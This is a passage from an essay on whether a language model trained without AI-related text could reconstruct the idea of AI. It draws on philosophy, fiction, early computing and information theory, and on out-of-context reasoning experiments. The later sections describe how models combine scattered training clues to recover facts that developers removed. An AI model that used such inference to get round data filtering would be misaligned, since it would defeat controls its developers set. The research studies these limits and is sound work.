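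A reader who rejects Descartes's conclusion can still use his argument as a specification for a machine that would pass his test. The machine would need a single arrangement of parts that worked for all subjects, which is roughly what a language model's weights are. Descartes never considers such an arrangement, but he says precisely what the machine would have to do with it. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed much the same test, judging machines by their conversation, but he expected them to pass.

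Descartes also remarks in the *Meditations* that when he looks down from his window he sees only hats and coats, which might cover automatic machines. His point is about perception. He judges that there are people under the hats, although his eyes show him only clothes. *Descartes 17th century turing test*, a forum post, quotes the remark as a worry about humanoid machines. The passage is less relevant than that reading suggests, but it would still give a model the idea that a machine could pass for a person in the street.

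In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *Der Sandmann* ("The Sandman", 1816), the student Nathanael mistakes a clockwork doll, Olimpia, for a woman and falls in love with her. At a ball he holds her hand and pours out his feelings, and she only sighs "Ach! Ach!" over and over. Nathanael concludes that she has a deep mind in which his whole being is reflected. When the truth comes out, the young men of the town become suspicious of their own sweethearts and ask them to sing a little out of time and to sometimes say things that require real thought.

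Olimpia would fail Descartes's test at once if anyone applied it properly. She passes with Nathanael because he reads meaning into her replies. Together, the two texts contain a test for minds and a warning that the tester may read in meaning that isn't there, which covers much of what people now discuss about chatbots.

How much of the idea of AI these stories contain depends on what that idea is. Donahue (2021) argues in *Android Linguistics* that the field originally aimed to build a machine that speaks, not one that thinks, and that what its researchers have pictured is closer to a literary character than to a biological human. If he is right, Zeira's question and Olimpia's sighs contain more of the idea than any description of a bronze body. But his claim is about the history of the field, and a story can include a character who speaks well, as Homer's attendants do, without explaining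 how.

### Thinking as calculation

Stories seldom explain how a made being thinks. Philosophers have tried to, because they wanted to know how people do it.

Thomas Hobbes gives the shortest account in *Leviathan* (1651), where he says that reasoning is "nothing but reckoning" with names. He argues that we can add and subtract words as we do numbers. Two names make a statement, two statements make a syllogism, and many syllogisms make a proof. In the introduction, he also suggests that watches and other self-moving engines have an artificial life, since a heart is only a spring and nerves are only strings.

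Hobbes doesn't say that an engine could reason, and the artificial man he cares about is the state. But that conclusion needs only one more premise, that a machine can add. Blaise Pascal had built an adding machine in the 1640s, so a reader with *Leviathan* and a description of Pascal's machine has all the premises for the idea of a reasoning machine. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz came close to combining them. He praised Hobbes's view of reasoning as computation, designed a calculator that could also multiply, and hoped for a symbolic language in which people could settle disputes by calculating. His example shows that a person can take the step, but a corpus that includes his work already contains much of the result, so a model that took the same step might only be following him.

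In *Man a Machine* (1747), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argues that a human being is a machine, and that thinking is something matter does when it is organised in the right way. He starts from the observation that fever, opium, hunger and coffee all change how a person thinks, which is hard to explain if thinking happens in a separate soul. He adds that muscles twitch and hearts beat for a while after removal from an animal, so matter can evidently move by itself. Descartes had already said that animals were machines, and the anatomy of apes is so close to ours that La Mettrie sees only a difference of degree between apes and humans.

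La Mettrie then mentions Jacques de Vaucanson, who had exhibited a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck. La Mettrie writes that the flute player took more skill to build than the duck, and that a talking machine would take even more, but that nobody should call it impossible any longer.

Hilary Putnam argued in a 1967 paper, now known as "The Nature of Mental States", that pain doesn't require any particular material. He was arguing against the theory that pain is a certain physical state of the brain. An octopus can probably feel pain, as can a lizard and a dog, and perhaps a creature from another planet could too. If the theory were true, all of these creatures would share one physical and chemical state whenever they were in pain, which is very unlikely because their bodies are so different. Putnam proposed that pain is instead a role that different physical states can play in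 different creatures. Injury causes the state, the state leads to avoidance, and it interacts with the creature's other states in certain ways.

Philosophers call the proposal functionalism. Multiple realizability is their term for the observation that different materials can play the same role. Putnam described the roles with an abstract machine that follows a table. For each state and input, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and the output. On this view, anything that follows the right table is in pain, whether it is made of nerves or something else. Putnam later gave the theory up, but it remains a standard topic in introductions to the philosophy of mind, so it would appear many times in a model's training text.

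### Arguments against thinking machines

A model could also learn about thinking machines from people who deny that there could be any. Leibniz thought that no mechanism could explain perception. In the *Monadology* (1714), he asks the reader to imagine a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until you could walk into it as you would a mill. Inside, he says, you would find only parts pushing against one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. He concludes that perception must belong to simple substances without parts.

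Leibniz's argument has well-known replies. For example, someone walking through an enlarged brain wouldn't see a perception either, yet brains seem to be involved in perceiving. But a model learns the same thing from the argument whether or not it works, because pretraining doesn't take truth into account. To predict Leibniz's paragraph well, the model has to process the phrase "a machine whose structure makes it think", even though Leibniz introduces the machine only to reject it.

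John Searle's Chinese room, from "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), describes its target in far more detail. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argues that a computer running a program also just handles symbols by their shapes, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

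The usual objection is that the man is only part of a larger system, which may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that there would be no system apart from him, and he still wouldn't understand. Defenders of the objection reply that a man who had memorised so much might contain a second mind that he knew nothing about. Searle accepted that machines can think, because he held that the brain is a machine and thinks. He objected only to the claim that a program is sufficient for thinking.

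Readers of Searle's Chinese room argument have to imagine a device that answers any question fluently by following rules for symbols, and to consider whether it understands what it writes. This is almost the complete idea of a reasoning machine, and from the outside the device behaves like a modern chatbot. But Searle named AI as his target, so a strict filter for AI text should remove his paper. Textbook versions are harder to classify because some discuss the man in the room as a puzzle about meaning and hardly mention computers.

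### Learning from books

In these cases, someone has to build in the abilities. Hephaestus forges his attendants, young Rossum designs his workers, and programmers write the rulebook for Searle's room. Putnam doesn't say where his machine table comes from. Only a few passages in this literature come close to describing a language machine that learns its abilities from text.

In the middle of *Frankenstein*, the creature hides in a hovel next to a cottage and watches the family through a crack in the wall. It learns its first words, such as "fire" and "milk", by noticing which sounds go with which things, and it learns to read by listening while the family teach a foreign visitor. Then it finds a bag containing *Paradise Lost*, a volume of Plutarch's *Lives* and Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, and gets most of its ideas about human life from these books. It learns how it was made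 from Victor's laboratory journal, which it finds in a coat pocket.

The creature in Shelley's *Frankenstein* reads *Paradise Lost* as a true history and looks for itself in the story. It first identifies with Adam, and later decides that it is more like Satan. Shelley therefore describes a made being that learns a role from a villain it reads about, which is very close to what Turner fears for language models. But her creature already has a brain like ours and uses it on books, as any child might, so she doesn't describe a mind that comes from the reading.

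La Mettrie comes close to the idea through his account of how people learned language. He thinks that people became what they are through words, and that somebody trained them to use words much as one trains an animal. He suggests teaching an ape to speak by the method that the physician Johann Conrad Amman had used with deaf pupils. The same short book argues that people are machines, and together the two claims imply that at least one kind of machine has learned language through training. But when La Mettrie imagines an artificial talker, he gives it more wheels and springs and doesn't mention training it.

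The strangest example is a machine that Jonathan Swift invented as a joke in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726). Gulliver visits an academy where a professor has built a large frame full of wooden blocks, with every word of the language on them. Pupils turn handles to rearrange the words, and a scribe writes down any three or four that would make part of a sentence. The professor expects the frame to let anyone, however ignorant, write books on philosophy, law or mathematics. He set it up to match the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech he had found in books.

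So fiction three centuries ago already had a machine that wrote text using statistics from existing text. But it lacks the most important step, because the next word doesn't depend on the words before it and a bad sentence changes nothing in the machine. The hundredth turn of the handles is no better than the first, and pupils have to throw the nonsense away.

The following table sets the elements of the idea against the texts that contain them.

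| Element | Stories and legends | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes it for a job | Homer's golden attendants, later golems, Čapek's robots | Aristotle's self-working tools |
| It follows orders to the letter | Some golems, the sorcerer's broom; Midas's wish, without a machine | None |
| It has its own aims and turns on people | Frankenstein's creature, Čapek's robots; slave revolts, without a machine | None |
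| It outgrows people gradually | Butler's machines | None |
| People mistake it for a person | Hoffmann's Olimpia | Descartes's hats and coats |
| It can hold a conversation | Homer's attendants, Frankenstein's creature | Descartes denies it, La Mettrie expects it, Searle supposes it |
| Its thinking is calculation | Faintly, the letter tables for golems | Hobbes; Searle, who argues against it |
| Its material doesn't matter | None as a general claim | Putnam |
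| It learns from books | Frankenstein's creature | La Mettrie, but only about people |
| It uses statistics of text | Swift's frame | None |
| It gains its abilities by adjusting itself to text | None | None |

Training on these texts would give a model the full idea of a made being, in so many versions that no single text would matter much. It would also give the model an outline of a reasoning machine, mostly from philosophers, with few details of how to build one. The only sources for a machine that learns language would be a chapter or two of Shelley, a few pages of La Mettrie and a satire. Since a model learns more from what appears often in its corpus, it would probably learn the rebellious servant much more thoroughly than the satire's frame of wooden blocks.

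The table also makes the remaining step look easier than it is. Whoever draws it up knows what a language model is, so they know which passages to take from Swift and Shelley and why they belong together. In the filtered model's training text, those passages would appear in two separate novels, with no sign that they were related.

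## Could computing and neuroscience supply the rest?

Stories and philosophy describe many artificial minds but rarely explain how one would work. Books on computing and on the brain are full of mechanisms, and most of them don't mention artificial minds. Someone who had read both kinds of book, but nothing about AI, could argue as follows:

1. One machine, given suitable instructions, can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following fixed rules.
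2. The symbols in the procedure can stand for anything, not only numbers.
3. Nerve cells behave like simple logical devices.
4. Experience changes the connections between nerve cells.
5. Therefore a machine might do what a brain does.

The texts behind the four premises had all appeared by 1949, while the name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955. But a reader can reject any of the steps, and some of the authors did.

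### Any procedure a clerk can follow

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) used "computer" to mean a person doing sums. He asked what such a person can calculate with a pencil and unlimited paper, divided into squares like a child's arithmetic book. The person can take in only so many symbols at a glance. They also have a finite number of "states of mind", because with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. What the person does next depends only on the symbols in view and their present state of mind.

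Turing then replaced the person with a machine that reads a tape one square at a time and has a finite number of conditions in place of states of mind. For each condition and symbol, a table lists what to write, which way to move and which condition comes next. One of his examples needs only four conditions. In the first, the machine prints 0 and moves right; in the second, it moves right again; in the third, it prints 1 and moves right; in the fourth, it moves right and returns to the first. It prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square after each.

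A Turing machine's table of rules is a list of symbols, so it can go on another machine's tape. Turing designed a machine that reads any such table and follows its instructions. This universal machine doesn't have to be rebuilt for a new job, because it only needs a new table.

Turing couldn't prove that his machines can calculate everything a person can. He admitted that all arguments for this are, fundamentally, "appeals to intuition". Few people dispute the claim now, partly because Alonzo Church had defined calculation very differently and the two definitions turned out to be equivalent. An easier objection is that Turing's claim covers only people who are calculating, and that someone who consoles a friend isn't following a procedure at all.

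He also proved that no machine can always determine correctly, from the table of a given machine, whether the given machine will ever print a 0. Nobody has shown that people can do better, so the proof does not justify some people's conclusion that minds are superior to machines.

### Symbols for things other than numbers

Lovelace had already seen in her 1843 *Notes by the Translator* that a calculating machine needn't be limited to numbers. The notes accompanied her translation of an article by Menabrea, an Italian engineer, about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Punched cards, like those that control the pattern in a Jacquard loom, would specify the engine's operations, and the numbers would be entered separately.

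Lovelace thought the engine "might act upon other things besides number" because it keeps operations apart from the things it operates on. The relations between those things would have to be expressible as operations. If the relations between notes in harmony could be expressed this way, for instance, the engine might compose music of any complexity. Turing's paper gives an example of symbols that stand for something else. It converts the table that defines each machine into a numeral, and the machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately becomes a number with 47 digits.

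A sceptic can object that conversation doesn't meet Lovelace's condition. Textbooks of harmony contain rules, but nobody has written down a full set of rules for conversation. Lovelace didn't claim more for the engine either. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what we know how to order it to do. Her notes mention "a thinking or of a reasoning machine", but only as another idea that, as far as she knew, nobody had put on record as a practical possibility.

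Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950. He argued that if any machine working in separate steps can originate something, the Analytical Engine could too, because it was universal and could imitate that machine given enough storage and speed. Lovelace's remark therefore fairly describes what anyone knew how to do with the engine, but it doesn't show that such engines can never originate anything. A reader could work out this reply from the 1936 paper alone.

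### Nerve cells as logic

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, connected this theory of calculation with the brain. They assumed that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't. In their model, a cell fires when a fixed number of its inputs are active at about the same time, unless an inhibitory input is also active. A cell's firing then corresponds to a statement that is true or false at a given moment.

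Take a cell with inputs from two others, A and B. If one active input is enough, the cell fires when A *or* B has just fired. If it needs both, it fires when A *and* B have. If B is inhibitory, the cell fires when A has fired *and* B has *not*. By combining such cells, McCulloch and Pitts could build a network for almost any condition on what the senses had recently detected. (A cell can't fire if nothing has fired before it.)

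"A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" uses an illusion as an example. A cold object that touches the skin for only a moment can feel warm, and a network of six cells is enough to reproduce this mistake. The cell for warmth fires if the heat receptor has fired, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The cell for cold fires only if the cold receptor was active for two steps in a row.

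Near the end of the paper, McCulloch and Pitts remark that a network of their idealized neurons can compute exactly what Turing's machines can, if it can read, write and move a tape. They also say that a system acts with a purpose if it responds to a difference between its input and some internal activity by reducing that difference. These brief remarks connect brains, purposes and computing machines, though the paper never proposes building anything.

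Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians and scientists often call McCulloch and Pitts's paper a landmark in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. The filter used by Tice and colleagues would probably remove her article but keep the paper. Her subtitle contains "neural networks", one of the terms that most often triggered the filter, whereas McCulloch and Pitts wrote "nervous nets".

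Real nerve cells are more complicated than McCulloch and Pitts's fixed networks. McCulloch and Pitts believed that fatigue in a cell depends on continuous electrical and chemical changes, and they denied that their networks were "a factual explanation" of it. In 1950, Turing acknowledged that the nervous system isn't a machine that moves in separate steps, since a small error in the size of one impulse may make a large difference to the next.

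He thought this mattered less than it seems to, and gave the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine with continuously moving parts. It might calculate the value of π as slightly off 3.14. A digital computer can't predict exactly which answer the analyser will give, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and it would then be very hard to tell the two machines apart. This is a good reply if the aim is to build something that behaves like *a* brain, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to copy one particular brain.

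### Connections that change

To explain learning, McCulloch and Pitts imagined a connection that is at first too weak to excite the next cell. If the next cell happens to fire while the connection is active, the connection works from then on. The psychologist Donald Hebb gave the best-known version of this idea in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so.

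A machine with a fixed table can learn even though its rules never change, because the strengths of the connections can be stored as numbers on the tape. The machine alters these numbers according to a rule in the table, just as it alters any other symbol.

Hebb's rule is a weaker premise than it looks because it contains no measure of error. It explains how a network could come to associate a bell with food, but it strengthens a connection whenever the cells fire together, even if the result is a mistake. A reader could accept that brains learn roughly this way and still not know why this would lead to speech.

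### From a simulated brain to a mind

If all four premises hold, a machine can calculate what a brain's cells will do next, but that isn't obviously the same as thinking. A computer that simulates rain produces no rain, but one that simulates somebody adding up a bill does add it up. Functionalists think minds are like addition in this respect, and Searle meant his Chinese room to show that they aren't. The dispute matters less for conversation than for feelings and understanding. A simulated answer to a question is still an answer, so a reader who agrees with Searle could still expect the machine to talk.

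Something can also be possible in principle but impractical. Turing cited estimates that a brain stores between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, and guessed that 10⁹ would be enough to hold a convincing conversation. The Manchester computer he used held about 165,000, so it would have needed about 6,000 times more storage. That didn't worry him as much as the time needed to write the program. At his rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years, even if none of their work had to be discarded.

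Someone who read only the texts of the 1940s could accept the whole argument and still think that nobody would ever build the machine. Even without any text on AI, a modern corpus would weaken the objection about size, because it contains advertisements for phones. A phone with 128 gigabytes of storage holds about 10¹² binary digits, a thousand times Turing's figure. The extra storage wouldn't remove the need for sixty programmers.

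So the argument adds working parts to the philosophers' outline of a reasoning machine. But the machine it describes is an imitation brain, and building one would require finding out how a brain is wired. The idea behind language models comes mainly from work on sending messages, and they aren't made by copying a brain.

### Guessing the next letter

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) asked, among other things, how much the statistical structure of messages could shorten the signals needed to send them. To show how much structure English has, he generated random imitations of it. Choosing each letter according to the two before it gave strings like "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT". Choosing each word according to the word before gave "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Shannon could do this without statistical tables. For pairs of letters, he opened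 a book at random, picked a letter, turned to another page, read on until he met the same letter, and wrote down the one after it.

The method works even on a single sentence, for example "the cat sat on the mat and the rat ate the hat". The letter t is followed by an h four times, a space four times and an e once. The last t has nothing after it. As probabilities, these counts are 4/9 (about 0.44) each for h and the space, and 1/9 (about 0.11) for e.

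The surprisal of a letter measures how unexpected it was. It is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to that letter, and the unit is the bit. The result of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of one bit. In the example, an h after t has a surprisal of 1.17 bits and an e has 3.17. Knowing one more letter makes the next one easier to predict:

| Characters known | What follows in the sentence | Probabilities | Average surprisal |
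|---|---|---|---|
| t | h 4 times, space 4 times, e once | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 1.39 bits |
| at | space 4 times, e once | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.72 bits |
| space, then t | h 3 times | 1.00 | 0 bits |

The entropy of English is the average surprisal left for a predictor that has the exact statistics of the language. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated it for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. If all 27 characters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.76 bits per character. Taking into account how often each character occurs reduces it to 4.03 bits. Also taking into account the previous character reduces it to 3.32, and the previous two to about 3.1.

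Shannon had no tables for longer strings, so he used a person. He wrote that anyone who speaks a language has "implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". His subject saw part of a passage and guessed the next letter until the guess was right. When the subject could see 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon used the share of letters that took one guess, two guesses and so on to calculate that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

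These bounds are rough. The passages came from one biography of Thomas Jefferson, and Shannon warned of considerable sampling error. But later work gave similar results. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) mentions a 1978 study that put the upper bound at 1.25 bits by having people gamble on the letters of the same text. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* suggests that the true value is 1.1 bits or less, which would make the next letter, on average, about as uncertain to a good reader as a coin toss.

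### From counting to fitting

Shannon's method can't predict as well as a person just by counting longer strings. In the sentence about the cat, no "o" follows a "t", so the counts give "to" a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. Longer contexts make this worse, because a table of all the possible ten-character strings, about 206 trillion of them, would be almost entirely empty. A better predictor has to apply what it learns about one context to similar ones, and for that it needs a formula with adjustable numbers instead of a table.

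Statistics textbooks explain how to adjust them. Suppose a spring stretches by 2 centimetres under a weight of one kilogram and by 3 centimetres under two. Someone wants to fit the formula "stretch = *w* × weight" by finding the *w* that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Gradient descent, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy described in 1847, starts with any *w*, calculates how steeply the error rises or falls there, and changes *w* in the direction that reduces the error.

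With *w* = 0, the slope of the error is 2 × [1 × (0 − 2) + 2 × (0 − 3)] = −16, which is negative, so increasing *w* will reduce the error. If each step subtracts 0.05 times the slope from *w*, then *w* goes to 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and keeps approaching 1.6, the value that minimizes the error. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, and the same procedure works with a million adjustable numbers.

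A reader has to make several substitutions to get from the spring to a language machine. The weight becomes the preceding letters, the stretch becomes a set of probabilities for the next letter, and the squared error becomes the surprisal of the letter that came next. The single number *w* becomes the strengths of the connections in a large network.

The cells of McCulloch and Pitts don't fit into this scheme as they stand. They either fire or don't, so a very small change to a connection usually leaves the output unchanged, and the error has no slope to follow. Logistic regression, a method used in medical statistics, has a suitable replacement. To estimate a patient's risk of heart disease, for example, it multiplies factors such as age and blood pressure by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and uses a smooth S-shaped curve to turn the total into a probability. Because the curve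 is smooth and always rising, a small change in a weight always changes the output a little.

A network of such smooth cells, adjusted by gradient descent until it predicts the text of a library well, is a language model. A person could assemble it from neuroscience, communication theory and medical statistics, but they would have to see that the nerve cell needs replacing and that a formula for heart disease can replace it.

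### Why would it talk?

A reader who put all of this together might still expect only a good way to shorten telegrams. Shannon used people's command of English to measure its statistics. His papers don't claim the reverse, that something with a good enough grasp of the statistics would have a command of English, and the idea of a language machine depends on that claim.

There is a reasonable argument for it. A predictor needs a fact to continue "the capital of Peru is", has to add to continue "34,957 plus 70,764 is", and has to work out what a person would say to continue an interview. A predictor can also write by repeatedly choosing a likely next letter, as Shannon did with his books. So a predictor that never made avoidable mistakes could give facts about geography, do sums and answer questions.

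The weak point is "never made avoidable mistakes". Sums are rare in ordinary text. Suppose that one character in ten thousand is a digit that only arithmetic could predict. A predictor that can't add has to guess among ten digits, which adds 3.3 bits of surprisal each time but raises its average by only about 0.0003 bits per character. It could score almost perfectly without being able to add. The theory doesn't show that gradient descent would find the method of addition for such a small improvement.

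The language models of the early 1990s would also have discouraged the idea. In 1992, a model based on counts of word triples in 583 million words of text achieved 1.75 bits per character. This isn't strictly comparable with Shannon's figure, because the texts were different, but it doesn't look far from the human range. Yet the model predicted each word from only the previous two, so after two words of an answer, the question would no longer be part of its input. Someone extrapolating from this could reasonably have concluded that prediction and conversation were different skills.

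Near the start of the paper on entropy, Mahoney states that predicting text as well as a human is "equivalent to solving the artificial intelligence problem". A strict filter has to remove this sentence, even though the paper is about the statistics of English. The largest part of the idea that a reader then has to reach by reasoning is the belief that prediction leads to conversation.

### What should a filter do with Turing's 1950 paper?

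Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* is about computing and philosophy, subjects that a test of reconstruction is supposed to keep in the training text. But it also opens with the question "Can machines think?" and answers it at length. Turing replaces the question with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He predicts that in about fifty years, computers will play so well that an average interrogator will have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

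In the paper, Turing also discussed machines that learn. To avoid needing the sixty programmers, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He pictured the child's mind as a notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He had taught one simple machine a few things this way. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was happening inside the pupil. He thought one way to start might be to give the machine good sense organs and teach it to understand and speak English.

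Turing's learning machine has a teacher but no library to learn from. The teacher trains it partly through rewards and punishments, which Turing saw carry very little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows. He therefore proposed giving the machine orders in a symbolic language as well. Predicting text also avoids the problem, because the next letter on the page gives the right answer to each guess without a teacher. Shannon's paper on guessing letters appeared in January 1951, three months after Turing's, but neither paper combines letter prediction with a learning machine.

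A filter that searches for words could remove one copy of Turing's paper and keep another. Turing never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence", but one reprint has it at the top of every second page. He also discusses consciousness, which counts as a negative noun in the filter of Tice and colleagues. If their list of intelligent entities includes the full phrase as well as "AI", the filter removes this reprint, but it could still keep a copy without the page heading.

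A test of whether a model can reconstruct the reasoning machine must exclude Turing's paper, because it states that idea in full. It is better to exclude the paper, and any textbook that summarises it, from a test of the learned language machine too, though the case is weaker because Turing doesn't mention learning from a body of text. A model that had read him would only have to replace the teacher with text, which is a much smaller step than getting from nerve cells and telegrams to a machine that talks. Keeping the paper would therefore test whether a model can improve on Turing.

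In the middle of the paper, though, Turing explains how a digital computer stores its instructions and why one such machine can imitate any other that works in separate steps. A filter that works on passages could keep most of this explanation and remove the rest of the paper, including Turing's replies to the objections. The model would then read Lovelace's statement that the engine can't originate anything, but not Turing's answer to it.

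## Can language models combine facts that no training document puts together?

The premises of the argument from computing and neuroscience come from different subjects, so they would appear in different documents in a filtered model's training data. To reach the idea of a language machine, the model would have to combine premises that no document puts together. Researchers have tested easier versions of this task, using hidden cities, invented married couples and an unusual English phrase.

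### How weak clues add up

Many weak clues can establish a fact that no document states. If z is the hidden fact, Bayes' rule gives its probability after reading as

p(z | documents) ∝ p(z) × p(document 1 | z) × p(document 2 | z) × …

Here p(z) is the probability of z before reading anything, and p(document | z) is the probability that somebody would write the document if z were true. Dividing the result for z by the result for "not z" gives the odds of z. The formula assumes that the documents are independent given z, which means that only z connects them.

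Suppose a filter has removed all text about AI, and z is the fact that machines can now write essays. Some traces would remain. A school goes back to handwritten exams, translators complain about falling fees, and a power company reports unexpected demand from data centres. Each of these could have other explanations, but suppose each is twice as likely if z is true as if it is false. One such document favours z by 2 to 1, two by 4 to 1, and ten by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. A reader who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against z would now think it about as likely to be true as false.

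If nine of the ten documents copy the tenth, the reader has only one clue. It favours z by 2 to 1, so the reader would still think z about 500 times less likely than its opposite. The starting probability also has to be above zero. Someone who has never thought of an essay-writing machine can't give it a probability, so the same ten documents will strengthen whatever explanations that person already has, such as a wave of cheating.

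Training adjusts weights to make each next token less surprising, without doing the calculation above or keeping track of hypotheses. In the example, representing z as true rather than false reduces surprisal by one bit per document, or ten bits in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. The network could get the same reduction by storing ten separate facts about exams, fees and electricity. With a million such documents, the shared explanation would reduce surprisal by much more, but gradient descent would still have to find it.

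Training may also lead a model to connect unrelated concepts. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments on five language models that a model draws conclusions from new facts by associating concepts, whether or not one causes the other. For example, a model might learn about several people who live in Lisbon, speak Portuguese and keep parrots. If it then learns that someone else lives in Lisbon, it may reasonably conclude that she speaks Portuguese, but it may also conclude, without good reason, that she keeps a parrot.

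Some theorists describe language models as inferring hidden causes. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a hidden task lies behind each document. If the text makes it clear that the task is to name somebody's profession, for instance, "physicist" becomes a likely next word. All the clues in that case are in the text the model is processing, whereas in the example of the essay-writing machines they are spread across ten documents that the model never processes together. When a model draws a conclusion from facts that were in its training data but aren't in the prompt, researchers call this out-of-context reasoning.

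The term covers several abilities. A model may infer a hidden value of a familiar kind, such as which city a code name stands for. It may chain two facts it has already learned. It may also form a concept of a kind of thing that no document describes. Reconstructing the learned language machine would require this last ability.

### A city known only by its distances

If developers remove a dangerous fact from the training data, can a model recover it from hints scattered across the rest? Treutlein and colleagues (2024) designed experiments to begin answering this in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model a little further) on statements about places with code names, for example that the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney is 16,900 kilometres. City 50337 was Paris, but no document included this fact. The team gave distances only to known cities at least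 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would reveal the answer, and changed the distances slightly so that the model couldn't recognise exact figures.

They did this for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements for each. The fine-tuned models then named the right city 56 per cent of the time, although the question contained no distances and the models wrote no intermediate reasoning. The models could also use what they had learned to choose a common local food, giving the correct dish an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

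The models probably learned the city's identity during training. If they had recalled the distances and worked out the city only when asked, GPT-3.5 should also have been able to identify it from distances in the prompt, but it failed when the team gave it up to 200 examples.

Another experiment by Treutlein and colleagues shows that training can combine clues that are almost useless on their own. The models saw the results of single coin flips, from coins that came up heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. A head favours the 80 per cent coin by 8 to 7, and a tail favours the other by 3 to 2. Even a hundred flips with 80 heads favour the 80 per cent coin by only about 13 to 1. The models weren't very accurate when asked for the bias. But for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, the team could tell which coin the model was trained on from the probability it gave to 80 per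 cent.

The results got worse as the hidden information became more complicated. In a task with 19 simple arithmetic rules, GPT-3.5 could often state a rule such as "add 14" after training only on its inputs and outputs, but it struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. In a harder version, the training data mixed two unnamed rules. The models identified the right pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly.

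The version without names is closer to a filtered model's situation, because a filter for AI text removes the word "AI", while "City 50337" gives the model a label to which it can attach every clue. A filtered model's clues would also be harder to find, since a clue such as a report of handwritten exams is one page among hundreds of millions. Treutlein and colleagues trained their models on almost nothing but clues.

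GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave both models. This suggests that the ability improves with size, although the two models may also differ in other ways. The team thought 2024 models were unlikely to reason like this where it mattered for safety, but much more capable models have appeared since.

### Turning towards a concept the model already has

GPT-3.5's training data had already mentioned Paris many times, so the model only had to connect the code name to a concept it already had. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found signs of this kind of connection inside Google's Gemma 3 12B. They repeated the city and arithmetic tasks, and also used one in which a model learns to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, and then has to describe its own attitude to risk.

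The researchers trained a small set of extra weights in one layer instead of changing the whole network. These weights pushed the model's internal activity along nearly the same line on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In effect, training had produced a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the activity towards some concept. When they trained such a vector directly, it worked as well as the extra weights or better on these tasks.

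For a model that had learned to choose safely, the words closest to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already has the concept, connected to everything else it has learned about it, and that fine-tuning only steers the model towards it. This would explain how narrow training could have such wide effects.

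The explanation isn't complete. The vectors that training found varied from run to run, and they looked very different from the obvious candidate for turning "City 12345" into London, which is the difference between the model's activity for the two names. The effect was also fragile, since the model almost completely failed the tests on cities and arithmetic when the researchers put extra weights in every layer. But if the explanation is broadly right, a model's success with hidden cities is poor evidence that it can form new concepts, because a vector can't steer it towards a concept it lacks.

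It would be better evidence about a model that has the idea of AI and only needs to work out that it is one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a similar test of whether models that had learned facts about invented chatbots could infer which one was speaking from how it behaved. GPT-4o managed this for one of the three chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini for none.

### Chaining two facts

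*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested whether language models can combine two facts taught in separate documents. For example, if Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing, then Russ's spouse was born in Showing. The study used 693 pairs of invented facts, so no model could have read the answers beforehand. The training documents stated each fact in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training text also included the combined question and its answer, to give the models practice. The test used the other 243.

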